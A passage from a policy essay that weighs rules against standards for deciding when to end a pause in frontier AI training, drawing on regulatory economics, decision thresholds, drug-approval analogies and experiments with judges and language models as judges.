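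A commitment can take new evidence into account. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from "activist" rules, which set out in advance how policy will respond to different circumstances. Central banks used activist rules when they tied interest rates to an unemployment threshold. A rule for ending a pause could require stronger security from a developer whose model scores higher on a cyberattack test. The drafters would still have to foresee the circumstances. Halac and Yared, who study limits on government borrowing, note that fiscal constitutions can't cover every shock, so some discretion may be best.

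The best amount of discretion depends on how strong the temptation will be. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) consider people who want to save but expect to be tempted to spend, and who will learn more about their needs later. They point out that full flexibility would be strictly better than full commitment if there were no temptation. When there is temptation, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving.

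The equivalent for a pause would be a short list of conditions that no decider may waive, with a panel free to demand more. For example, the law might forbid any restart until an outside body can shut the training run down, and leave everything else to the panel. A result about household saving is only a loose guide to AI policy, but this approach is useful in practice because drafters can put conditions that go out of date slowly in the minimum and leave those that go out of date quickly to the panel.

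None of this works if the body that wrote the rule can rewrite it the day before the decision. A company that sets its own test can usually do that. States would find it harder to rewrite a test set by treaty, but that would also make mistakes harder to correct.

### What developers know about their own costs

Under a standard, developers can influence the requirement by what they do before anyone sets it. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that would like to require strict safeguards if firms can provide them cheaply, but can't see what they would cost each firm. Under a rule, the regulator has to guess those costs. Under a standard, the firms choose their safeguards first, then the regulator looks at what they chose and sets one requirement for everybody. Firms that did too little pay extra to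 catch up.

With many small firms, no single firm can sway the result, and their choices can reveal what safeguards cost. In one of the paper's examples, strict safeguards are worth 0.5 to society and cost a firm either 0.1 or 1. The best rule yields an expected net benefit of zero and the standard yields 0.076, even though the low-cost firms do more than necessary 55% of the time. The standard's advantage grows as the regulator becomes less certain about costs. It disappears if catching up is expensive, because the firms then all make the same choice and the regulator learns nothing.

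A single large firm knows the regulator is watching it, so if its costs are low, it has a reason to act as though they were high. If catching up is also expensive, the firm can do the minimum and rely on the regulator not to insist on more. Kotowski and colleagues conclude that the regulator would do better to announce a strict rule at the start when it has good reason to think the firm's costs are low. But if catch-up costs are moderate, the standard can be better even for a single firm.

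Frontier AI has only a few developers, so it is closer to the single-firm case. A developer could spend the pause building a data centre that is hard to isolate from the internet, then argue that rebuilding it would cost billions.

But the regulator in this model gives way because strict safeguards cost a high-cost firm more than they are worth to society. If the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, they would be worth almost any price, and the regulator wouldn't need to know what they cost. Developers would then gain more by disputing the danger than by exaggerating the cost. Kotowski and colleagues assume the regulator knows how much good the safeguards do, but acknowledge that this may be hard to know in practice. For AI, how much good the safeguards do may be the main thing in dispute.

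Rules protect less against this kind of influence than they do in the model, because the people who write them can be influenced too. Mahoney and Sanchirico point out in *General and Specific Legal Rules* that people who write a specific rule typically rely on the regulated parties for information, and that those parties may try to shape the rule to suit themselves. Writing the rule early moves the lobbying to a time when less money may be at stake.

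### When later information is worth the loss of commitment

Waiting is worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents, by letting the decider use newer information, cost more than the mistakes it causes by exposing the decider to pressure. If all mistakes cost the same, the condition is:

(1 − *f*) × *m* > *s*

Here *f* is the chance that an early rule still fits, *m* is the chance that an outdated rule gives the wrong answer, and *s* is the chance that pressure leads someone deciding late to the wrong answer. If *s* is zero, waiting is always at least as good as writing the rule early, which matches what Amador and colleagues found for a saver who faces no temptation.

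Suppose that an outdated rule gives the wrong answer half the time, and that tests have a 12-month half-life.

| When the drafters fix the rule | Chance it still fits | The early rule is better if pressure misleads the late decider more than |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months before the decision | 25% | 37.5% of the time |
| 12 months before | 50% | 25% of the time |
| 3 months before | 84% | 8% of the time |

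A rule written two years before the decision is better than deciding late only if the late decider would be quite easily swayed, but one written three months before can be better even if the decider is much harder to sway. Drafters could therefore keep most of the benefit of commitment, with little risk that the test will go out of date, by setting it shortly after a pause begins and before any developer has asked to restart. They would have to work fast, and they would already be under some pressure.

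The formula generously assumes that the late decider is perfectly informed and that the early drafters face no pressure. It also doesn't distinguish false holds from false restarts. An outdated rule could cause either, while pressure from developers during a pause would mostly cause false restarts. If false restarts are much worse, commitment is worth more than the table suggests.

### Principles first and rules later

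Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles and moving to rules later. In effect, they judge that early regulation gains more from flexibility than it loses in commitment. They considered how specific the law could be about each of nine safety practices that the UK government had listed. In their view, rules on what developers must report can already be quite specific, because regulators know roughly what to ask for and developers have reasons to withhold it. Requirements for dangerous-capability evaluations should stay abstract, since the science is young and developers know best how to bring out what their own models can do. They think requirements for companies' scaling policies, which typically include a commitment to pause if safeguards fall short, should also stay abstract. A test for ending a pause would draw heavily on both practices, which are still immature.

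The proposal depends on regulators and outside experts watching developers closely, and on governments urgently hiring people who can judge a safety case. If governments adopted the principles without the oversight, developers would largely decide for themselves.

It also rests on seven assumptions, some of which a pause might change. Schuett and colleagues assume that safety practices are still at an early stage, and a long pause would give them time to mature. They assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, but they can't tell which form of regulation this favours, because a developer could exploit a vague principle or game a precise rule. They think more rules might be preferable if adequate safety measures existed, if people outside the companies could develop such measures about as well as the companies can, and if legal certainty were a key objective, as it could be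 in a treaty between rivals.

Regulation can become less specific over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants but moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island and the industry found them burdensome. Schuett and colleagues add that the nuclear regulators started out with more expertise than the industry, which is certainly not true of AI.

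Later writers have mostly agreed that the rules should be flexible. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) cites the proposal when it recommends principles-based requirements for the UK, with a regulator that can adapt its rules before they "ossify". The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) strengthened its criticism of thresholds based only on training compute and put more emphasis on updating. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses an early compute measure as its example of how a proxy can fail, and says any threshold in law should be open to change.

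*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a different kind of hardening, in which companies would at first only notify the government of a planned training run. Later they might have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval. The regulator's power grows at each step, but "acceptably safe" remains a standard.

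*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as fearing that abandoning fixed limits, or "binary thresholds", could have a "frog-boiling effect", with risk escalating gradually. A panel that always compares a request with the last one it granted could, over several restarts, end up allowing more risk than anyone would have accepted at the outset.

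A plan to turn principles into rules later is a promise, so it is subject to Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem. Schuett and colleagues expect the change to come as best practices emerge and regulators build capacity. Somebody has to judge when that has happened, and companies that do well under a loose principle will have an incentive to argue that it hasn't happened yet.

### Revision dates and expiry dates

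Lawmakers can instead write a rule now and set a date to revise it. Kaplow points out that regulators and legislatures often revise detailed rules, including tax codes. A rule is less useful as guidance if people expect it to change, but it may still be better than no guidance in the meantime.

Suppose drafters spend $20 million on a rule and then revise it every six months for $3 million. Over two years, three revisions add $9 million, and no version is more than six months old. With a 12-month half-life, the chance that the rule fits never falls below about 71%, compared with 25% for a two-year-old rule. If the drafters knew the date of the decision, they could save the $9 million by writing the rule once, shortly beforehand. The extra money is worth spending if nobody knows when the decision will come and each update is a revision rather than a whole new rule.

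Each revision also gives developers another chance to argue for a weaker test. A treaty could limit this by letting a technical body replace an outdated evaluation with an equally demanding one, but requiring a vote of the member states to accept more risk. The body would need some discretion to judge whether two evaluations are equally demanding.

An expiry date forces the drafters to return to the question, but deadlines have a mixed record. Farber argues in *Racing the clock* that they often speed up lawmaking only modestly, can make decisions worse, and can encourage brinkmanship when missing them would have drastic consequences. Kamin describes in *Legislating crisis* how the US Congress repeatedly scheduled unpleasant events, such as government shutdowns and automatic spending cuts, and damaged the economy and federal agencies as the dates arrived.

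Governments' incentives to agree on a new test therefore depend on what happens if the old one expires first. If the pause lapses with the test, a government that wants training to resume only has to block the replacement. A government that wants a permanent pause can do the same if training stays halted with no test in force. Both would gain less from stalling if a panel could decide under a general standard whether training can resume until the new test is ready.

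Delaying a rule's start date can make it easier to agree on. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* discusses the idea that lawmakers may accept a difficult reform that takes effect later when they would reject one that takes effect immediately. States might agree to a strict test two years ahead, before they know whose models it would hold back, but the test would then be two years old when it first applied.

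Another option is to let the rules change in only one direction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that would enforce rules on what AI chips may compute, and suggests a ratchet under which the rules could only become more permissive. After an incident and a pause in frontier research, the devices might block everything above a moderate compute limit, then allow exceptions one type of work at a time. Chip owners wouldn't have to fear a later update imposing abusive demands. But regulators couldn't tighten the rules if the evidence got worse, so a mistaken exception would be permanent.

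## The costs of restarting too soon and of waiting too long

Restarting too soon could do far more harm than waiting too long, so someone who tries only to make as few mistakes as possible will restart too readily. If there is a 10% chance that training is unsafe, restarting is the right decision nine times out of ten, but waiting is still better if the tenth case would be a catastrophe.

### The decision threshold

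Let *p* be the probability that training is unsafe, *L* the loss from a false restart and *D* the loss from a false hold. Restarting causes a loss only if training is unsafe, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Staying paused causes a loss only if training is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Restarting has the lower expected loss when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to:

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

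If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If *L* is 999 times *D*, the threshold is 0.1%, and the decider should stay paused unless they are more than 99.9% sure that training is safe.

*D* depends on how long a refusal lasts. If a panel can reconsider next month, a false hold loses one month of whatever the training would have produced. If nobody will reconsider for ten years, the loss is perhaps 120 times as large, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 11%. A decision-maker who can revisit the question soon should therefore be stricter each time.

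The threshold also determines how good the evidence has to be. Suppose a panel initially puts the chance that training is unsafe at 10%, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety. To reach a threshold of 999 to 1, the evidence has to multiply those odds by 111. Passing a test that safe models pass 90% of the time would be enough only if unsafe models passed it less than about 0.8% of the time.

Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence nine times stronger than that. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is roughly in that position. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. That is 500 times the threshold, although the figure covers the whole development of such systems and a single restart would account for only part of it.

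If the starting estimate is above the threshold and the evidence is inconclusive, training stays halted. A threshold of 0.1% therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, unless nearly everyone already believes that training is safe.

### Drafting costs beside the stakes

With the invented drafting costs used earlier, a standard that is used only once costs $12 million less than a rule. If a false restart would cost $1 trillion, and either the rule or the standard makes one 0.1 percentage points less likely than the other, that difference is worth $1 billion. A difference of 0.0012 percentage points, or about one in 83,000, would cancel the $12 million saving, and nobody could measure the accuracy of a panel or a test that finely.

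So drafting costs hardly matter for a decision this large, which favors whichever form is more accurate, and that could be a rule or a standard. Drafting costs matter more when the stakes are smaller. If a company is restarting one job after a contained incident and could lose at most $100 million, a rule would have to cut the chance of that loss by 12 percentage points to make up for the extra $12 million it costs to draft.

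### Strictness and form

Such high stakes do not by themselves favor a rule or a standard, because drafters can make either form as strict as they like. A rule can require a score below 2% on the cyberattack test instead of 20%, and a standard can tell the panel to refuse unless it is 99.9% confident. Either form can also be lax, as when a rule sets a loose threshold or a panel gives developers the benefit of the doubt.

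A stricter test produces fewer false restarts but more false holds. The form of the test affects how many more false holds there are for each false restart avoided. In the following example, 10% of requests concern unsafe training, a false restart costs $1 trillion and a false hold costs $1 billion.

| Test | Unsafe requests granted | Safe requests refused | Expected loss per request ($ billion) |
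|---|---|---|---|
| Lax rule | 10% | 10% | 10.1 |
| Strict rule | 2% | 40% | 2.4 |
| Lax standard | 8% | 10% | 8.1 |
| Strict standard | 1% | 40% | 1.4 |

Restarting too soon would do far more harm than waiting too long, so the strict tests are clearly better, even though they refuse four times as many safe requests. The standard beats the rule in this example only because of the assumed error rates, and swapping those rates would make the rule better. Choosing between a rule and a standard requires evidence about how often each lets unsafe training through.

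That evidence is hard to get at the accuracy required. To be 95% confident that a test passes unsafe models less than 0.1% of the time, someone would have to run it on about 3,000 unsafe models without a single wrong pass. Researchers could perhaps build thousands of small models with deliberate flaws and run an automated test on all of them, although these might differ from the models that matter. A panel that takes four months over each safety case could never review that many. Rules therefore have the advantage that their error rate is easier to measure, although this doesn't make the rate low.

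### Systematic errors and variable ones

Because the same rule applies to every model, any gap in the cyberattack test affects all of them. But outsiders can read the rule and find the gap before anyone relies on it. Developers can find it too, though some may prefer not to report it.

Under a standard, mistakes depend on who sits on the panel, how well the developer presents its case and how badly people want training to resume. One panel might refuse a request that another would grant. Critics can study past decisions but can't check future ones in advance. The mistakes may also be biased in one direction, since after a year of idle data centres every member of every panel may favour resuming.

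In ordinary law, variable mistakes partly cancel out over many cases, as when one court awards too much and another too little. Mistakes about restarting don't cancel out in this way, because no number of wrongly refused requests makes up for a catastrophe caused by one false restart. Applying one rule to every request can therefore be safer than judging each request separately. Suppose five developers with unsafe models ask to restart, and there is a 5% chance that the rule has a gap that lets all of them through. The chance of at least one false restart is then 5%. If five separate panels each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a request, it would be about 23%.

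The average number of false restarts is the same in both cases, because the rule rarely fails, but when it does, all five developers restart wrongly. The rule is therefore better if one false restart is enough for a catastrophe, but no better if the damage grows with the number of restarts. A single panel that treated all five developers alike would have the same advantage as the rule.

### Repeated requests and several deciders

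If a decider wrongly grants an unsafe request with probability *e*, and makes *N* independent decisions, the chance of at least one false restart is:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

If each decision has a 2% chance of letting an unsafe system through, a developer that applies every month for 24 months has a 38% chance of getting one through at least once. To keep that total at 2%, the error rate for each decision would have to be below 0.09%.

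The 38% assumes that each month's result is independent of the others. If the same model takes the same test every time, the results will be nearly identical and the total will stay close to 2%. The results become more independent if the developer adjusts its model after each failure or argues its case before a new panel. A regulator could limit how far the total rises by capping the number of requests, or by refusing to hear a new one until the developer shows what has changed.

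Frequent hearings make a false restart more likely, but they also correct false holds. If a safe model fails a monthly test 40% of the time, and the results are independent, the average delay is under three weeks and the chance of six failures in a row is only 0.4%.

Having several decision-makers creates much the same problem as repeated requests. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each take an action that affects everybody. They all want what is best for everyone, and each independently estimates whether the action would do good. The action happens whenever the most optimistic person favours it, so it happens too often even if nobody is biased. In one example, the action is bad enough that each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With four people, the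 chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%.

If five governments could each end their own part of a pause, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that training was safe, there would be a 23% chance of at least one restarting. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in such a group should share their evidence, or hold back unless their own estimate is well above the point at which they would act if they were the only one deciding. In their model, the margin above that point nearly doubles when the group grows from two people to four.

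Requiring everyone to agree causes the opposite error, continuing the pause when a restart would be safe, which Bostrom and colleagues illustrate with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If each of five governments objects to a safe restart 20% of the time, at least one will object 67% of the time. With the same error rates, a majority vote of the five would wrongly restart 0.1% of the time and wrongly continue the pause 6% of the time. But these figures assume the governments judge independently, which they wouldn't if they all read the same safety case.

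### Drug approval as a worked case

Drug regulators face a similar choice, and economists have estimated the harm from both errors. By convention, a trial should give an ineffective drug no more than a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever disease it treats. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what this limit would be if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to minimise the expected harm to patients.

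An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), rates the harm from each error on a scale where death is 1. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects, rated 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, rated 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. These values come from US data on deaths and disability. The model assumes that half of the drugs in trials work, and it also counts the harm to patients during the trial and the harm from making everyone else wait for the result.

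For pancreatic cancer, Isakov and colleagues find that the best trial would let an ineffective drug pass between 23.9% and 27.8% of the time, roughly ten times the conventional rate. For prostate cancer the best rate is between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional rate is slightly too lenient.

These percentages are the chance that an ineffective drug passes. The threshold formula instead uses the chance that a drug is ineffective given its results. For pancreatic cancer, *D* is 0.71 and *L* is 0.07, so a regulator should approve a drug with up to a 91% chance of being ineffective. For prostate cancer the limit is 42%. A drug that only just passes the best trial in the 2015 version has almost exactly those chances of being ineffective, so the two methods agree.

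Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to complain that a regulator is too cautious without stating the costs and benefits for patients. The same applies to complaints about an AI pause. Their proposal shows that a regulator can account for the costs of errors and still use rules, since each disease would have a fixed pass mark derived from a formula that anyone can check.

The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. According to the commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach to trial design in the guidance is still to calibrate to the conventional error rate. If a regulator with decades of data on drugs and diseases still starts from a conventional number, a body overseeing an AI pause, with no comparable data, would probably do so too. The FDA can also withdraw a drug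 from the market, but that body couldn't reverse a catastrophe.

### What a delay costs

For a patient with pancreatic cancer, a false hold is about ten times worse than a false approval. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

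In the simplest version of the model, the average person has 40 years left to live, and safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. The threshold formula gives the same answer. Each person loses 40 years if the launch is disastrous and 1,360 years if a safe system is never launched, and 1,360 divided by 1,400 is about 97%.

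That compares launching now with never launching, but a pause normally offers the choice of launching later. Bostrom therefore also works out the best date when safety research steadily reduces the risk. The formula for that date implies that the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to:

Acceptable risk = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The starting risk affects the length of the wait but doesn't appear in the formula.

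The result depends heavily on *m*₀. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, because people have 40 years left on average. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Carlsmith also suggests looking at civilisation as a whole, which might face a 0.1% yearly risk of destruction from causes other than AI. The table applies the formula to all three figures, assuming that research cuts the risk by 10% a year.

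| What a year of delay costs | Acceptable risk at launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom) | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 0.75% of people die (Carlsmith) | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.1% risk to civilisation (Carlsmith) | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

For a delay of a year or two, 0.75% is the better figure because it is the share of people who would die each year. Bostrom's 2.5% spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining lives, although most of those deaths will come decades from now. Over a long delay, people alive today would age and their death rate would rise, so the 11 and 20 years in the second row are probably too long.

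Research is also unlikely to progress steadily. Bostrom expects the risk to fall fastest in the weeks and months after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself, and more slowly after that. If so, the best pause often starts once the system exists and lasts a few months or a few years. Bostrom advises moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to slow down before full deployment, which is an argument against halting training early.

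Carlsmith favours more delay, mainly because future generations count too. On Carlsmith's figures, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which seems easy to achieve for at least a few years. Binder (2021) also weighs the risks to humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational, but called any such estimate very speculative.

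Bostrom's figures leave out future generations. He opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by advising readers not to fixate on the numbers, and notes that the analysis sets aside the aim of minimising existential risk. The 97% figure is therefore not a recommendation to launch at that level of risk.

### When more waiting stops helping

None of the acceptable risks in the table is as low as 0.1%. The simple threshold assumes that staying paused avoids the danger for good, but if developers will eventually restart, waiting helps only by making the restart safer. There is less reason to wait when research slows down. If research cut the risk by 1% a year instead of 10%, the acceptable risk in the bottom row would rise from 0.9% to 9%.

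Carlsmith objects to ending a pause only after a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus, because civilisation faces other dangers while it waits. The decision therefore has to depend on what another year would gain and lose. A rule that permits a restart only when the risk is below 0.1% doesn't account for this unless the drafters add a condition about the pace of research. A panel can weigh these things, but it could also use slow progress as an excuse to give in to developers.

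Staying paused also prevents less harm if another developer carries on. If there is a 50% chance that another developer would cause the same catastrophe anyway, staying paused prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the chance is 90%, the threshold is about 1%. Carlsmith estimates that, at recent rates of algorithmic progress, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader paused. He therefore expects the appropriate safety standard to change if unapproved projects start catching up.

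One way to handle this is to make the end of the pause depend on what others do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause by a single company that would resume training if no others followed. Irving warns that companies would have to judge whether their pause was working from ambiguous evidence, which they rarely act on. Setting a deadline and listing the companies that must have joined by then would replace much of this judgement with a rule.

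Carlsmith also worries that restraint itself could do harm. Enforcing a worldwide pause could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. International approval of restarts would also be difficult, because a safety case may contain a country's most valuable technical secrets and the examiners may include its rivals. A rule based on a few test scores would probably reveal less than a full safety case, which gives states a reason to prefer it regardless of its accuracy.

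### Whether a pause could be undone

Some writers doubt the assumption made so far that a false hold can be corrected later. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, because AI progress depends on the momentum of investment and markets are easily frightened. Bostrom lists a temporary moratorium becoming a permanent ban as one way a pause could backfire.

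Even a small chance that a false hold becomes permanent raises the threshold a lot. Let *L* again be 999 times *D*, and suppose that never developing advanced AI would be as bad as the catastrophe. If each false hold has a 1% chance of becoming permanent, its expected cost rises elevenfold and the threshold goes from 0.1% to 1.1%.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it hard to understand the worry that AI development might not restart for an extremely long time. Grace considers this risk low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, and regards the stakes of over-regulating as minuscule compared with those of under-regulating. Losing investors for several years seems quite plausible, but losing them forever would require every later generation to make the same choice. Only a permanent loss would justify treating the harm as comparable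 to a catastrophe.

Bostrom thinks endless postponement is a greater danger when a single international body has broad discretion over when to end the pause, since its members may always find a reason to wait a little longer. A rule that developers could realistically meet would protect against that. But Bostrom also doubts that regulators could specify sensible safety criteria precisely enough, and a limit that nobody can meet would also make the pause permanent.

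In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how risky the system is, and tests give imperfect information about it. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing the tests and to wait if it keeps failing, which a fixed date doesn't allow. Either a rule or a standard could implement this policy, provided that the decider is willing to act on the results.

People who agree that the risk must become very small can still disagree about how long that takes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that pausing is infeasible and undesirable and that developers can build AI safely. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a threshold of 0.1% requires a long pause, and the chance that the pause becomes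 permanent deserves more weight.

### When the losses are too uncertain

For a limited incident, people can estimate *L* and *D* fairly well. A company knows roughly what a month of idle computers costs, and it can compare a possible cyberattack with past ones. For a decision that might lead to superintelligence, the estimates depend on whether future generations count, how much longer people might live and whether a pause would ever end. Depending on those assumptions, the threshold ranges from 0.1% to 97%. Someone who treats extinction as an infinite loss gets a threshold of zero and would never restart.

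The formula can't justify choosing 0.1% over 0.3% in such a case, and nobody can estimate the probability of danger that precisely. The formula still helps when every assumption the deciders take seriously leads to the same answer. If their thresholds run from 0.1% to 6%, they should all stay paused at a risk of 30% and all restart at 0.01%. At 2% they will disagree, and further testing will settle the disagreement only if it moves the estimate out of that range.

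Such disagreements are partly about values, on which technical experts have no special authority, and partly about how the rest of the world would behave. States could therefore set the acceptable level of risk themselves and leave a panel to judge whether a developer has met it. They would have to reconsider that level if research stalled or a project outside the pause began to catch up.

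## Experiments on how people and AI models apply rules and judge evidence

The closest experimental evidence on how people apply rules and standards comes from law, where researchers have asked judges and students to decide test cases. The usual cost comparison rests on two doubtful assumptions: that a clear rule settles what the decision-maker will do, and that people who misapply a standard are about as likely to be too strict as too lenient.

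### Predictable mistakes

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, keeps the cost comparison and adds psychological findings on how people depart from rational choice, such as the self-serving bias, a tendency to read ambiguous information in one's own favour. In one set of experiments, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they were playing. A vague standard is more open to biased reading than a rule is, so Korobkin expects standards to produce more litigation than economists had assumed.

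A developer would probably overrate its own safety case in the same way and ask to restart before it was ready. If each restart under a standard took two full hearings on average instead of one, applying the standard would cost $14 million per restart instead of $7 million, and the break-even number in the earlier invented example would fall from 3 to about 1.4.

People also show hindsight bias: once they know that something happened, they overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Even well-trained people have trouble avoiding this. Korobkin therefore expects courts applying a standard of reasonableness to be too harsh on conduct that turned out badly. A court applying a rule only checks whether certain facts were present, so it has fewer chances to make this mistake.

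Hindsight can't directly distort a decision to restart training, because the decision comes before the outcome. But it could distort a panel's judgment if the panel has to decide whether a developer took reasonable care before the incident that caused the pause. Panel members also know that people will judge their approval in hindsight if training goes wrong, which gives them a reason to refuse safe requests. Korobkin suggests hiding the outcome from whoever judges the conduct, or tying the standard to industry practice. Neither would work well here, because the panel needs to study the incident and the industry has few settled practices.

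Vivid events distort judgment too. After a cyberattack, a panel might examine hacking closely and neglect biological weapons. A checklist written before the attack would help, but people drafting one in the month afterwards would probably have the same preoccupation.

Rules can also change what people think is acceptable. Korobkin imagines a law against noise above 100 decibels at night. Inconsiderate people will play their stereos at 99 decibels, and considerate people may do so too, because they take the law to mean that 99 is fine. Similarly, a conscientious developer that would have isolated its machines anyway might decide that a score of 19% on the cyberattack test is enough. On the other hand, well-meaning developers can see what others expect of them much more clearly from a number than from a phrase like "adequate safeguards".

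Korobkin doesn't think these biases favour rules or standards overall. But they mean that the $7 million figure for applying a standard may be too low, and that a panel's mistakes could lean in one direction.

### Judges and law students

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The judges read invented briefs about a single, easily understood legal issue. Spamann and Klöhn varied a weak precedent and the defendant's legally irrelevant personal characteristics. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more.

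The precedent had no detectable effect, but judges upheld the decision 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

That is a problem for the idea that a panel's decisions will gradually turn a standard into a rule. Developers would study the panel's published reasons to learn what it requires. If something else had influenced the panel's decisions, such as how much the members liked or trusted the company, the published reasons would mislead developers.

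The experiment had only about 16 judges for each defendant, so by a rough calculation the true gap could be anywhere between 10 and 80 points. The result for the precedent is just as imprecise, so the experiment could easily have missed its effect even if it swayed a quarter of the judges.

Klerman and Spamann (2022) compared rules and standards directly in a later experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case, and varied which outcome the law favoured, whether the law was a rule or a standard, and which party was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions, or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. Unlike in the earlier experiment, they found no evidence that sympathy mattered.

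The experiment is too small to show that it hardly matters whether a resumption test is a rule or a standard. The three variations produce eight versions of the case, with seven or eight judges for each. Testing whether rules constrain judges more than standards means comparing the law's effect on about 30 judges who had a rule with its effect on about 30 who had a standard. The margin of error on that comparison is roughly 50 percentage points either way, so the experiment might miss even a large difference.

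A numerical limit also leaves less to interpret than most legal rules. Lawyers in a lawsuit can argue about what the law means, but few people can dispute whether 23% is below 20%, although they can question whether someone ran the test properly. The experiments are more relevant to a worded rule, such as a requirement that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities.

Larger samples would be easier to get if students could stand in for judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools on the same task. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy but not with the law, and the reverse was true of the students. Since two groups with similar legal training can behave so differently, we can't safely infer from either how a panel of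 AI researchers or diplomats would behave.

*Blinking on the Bench* (2007) argues that judges seem able to apply legal rules to facts, which counts against the view that they decide purely by hunch. The evidence doesn't show that judges ignore the law, but publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that people will follow it, so the practical lesson for a resumption test is to check whether deciders do.

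### Language models as judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o in *Judge AI* (2025). Like the students and unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's characteristics. Prompting it to act more like a human judge made no difference. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time in the car accident case, while the judges did so about half the time.

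Language models may therefore be good at applying a written rule cheaply and consistently to every developer. But a model that follows a rule faithfully will also reproduce the rule's gaps, such as a cyberattack test's failure to cover a new method of attack. The AI judge might also share the flaws of the system it is judging, especially if the same company built both.

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that once predictions are easy to make, lawmakers will be able to write extremely detailed rules and tell each person exactly what the law requires in their situation. A driver might see a speed limit calculated for that road in that weather, instead of a fixed limit or an instruction to drive reasonably. Lawmakers would set a general aim, as they do with a standard, and the driver would still get the certainty of a rule.

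Standards also become easier to apply when a machine can easily predict what a court would decide. The effect of such prediction on the break-even number therefore depends on which costs fall most. The table again uses the invented figures, in millions of dollars.

| What becomes cheaper | Rule: drafting, each use | Standard: drafting, each use | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20, 1 | 2, 7 | 3 |
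| Everything, by 90% | 2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.7 | 3 |
| Only drafting the rule | 5, 1 | 2, 7 | 0.5 |
| Only applying the standard | 20, 1 | 2, 2.5 | 12 |

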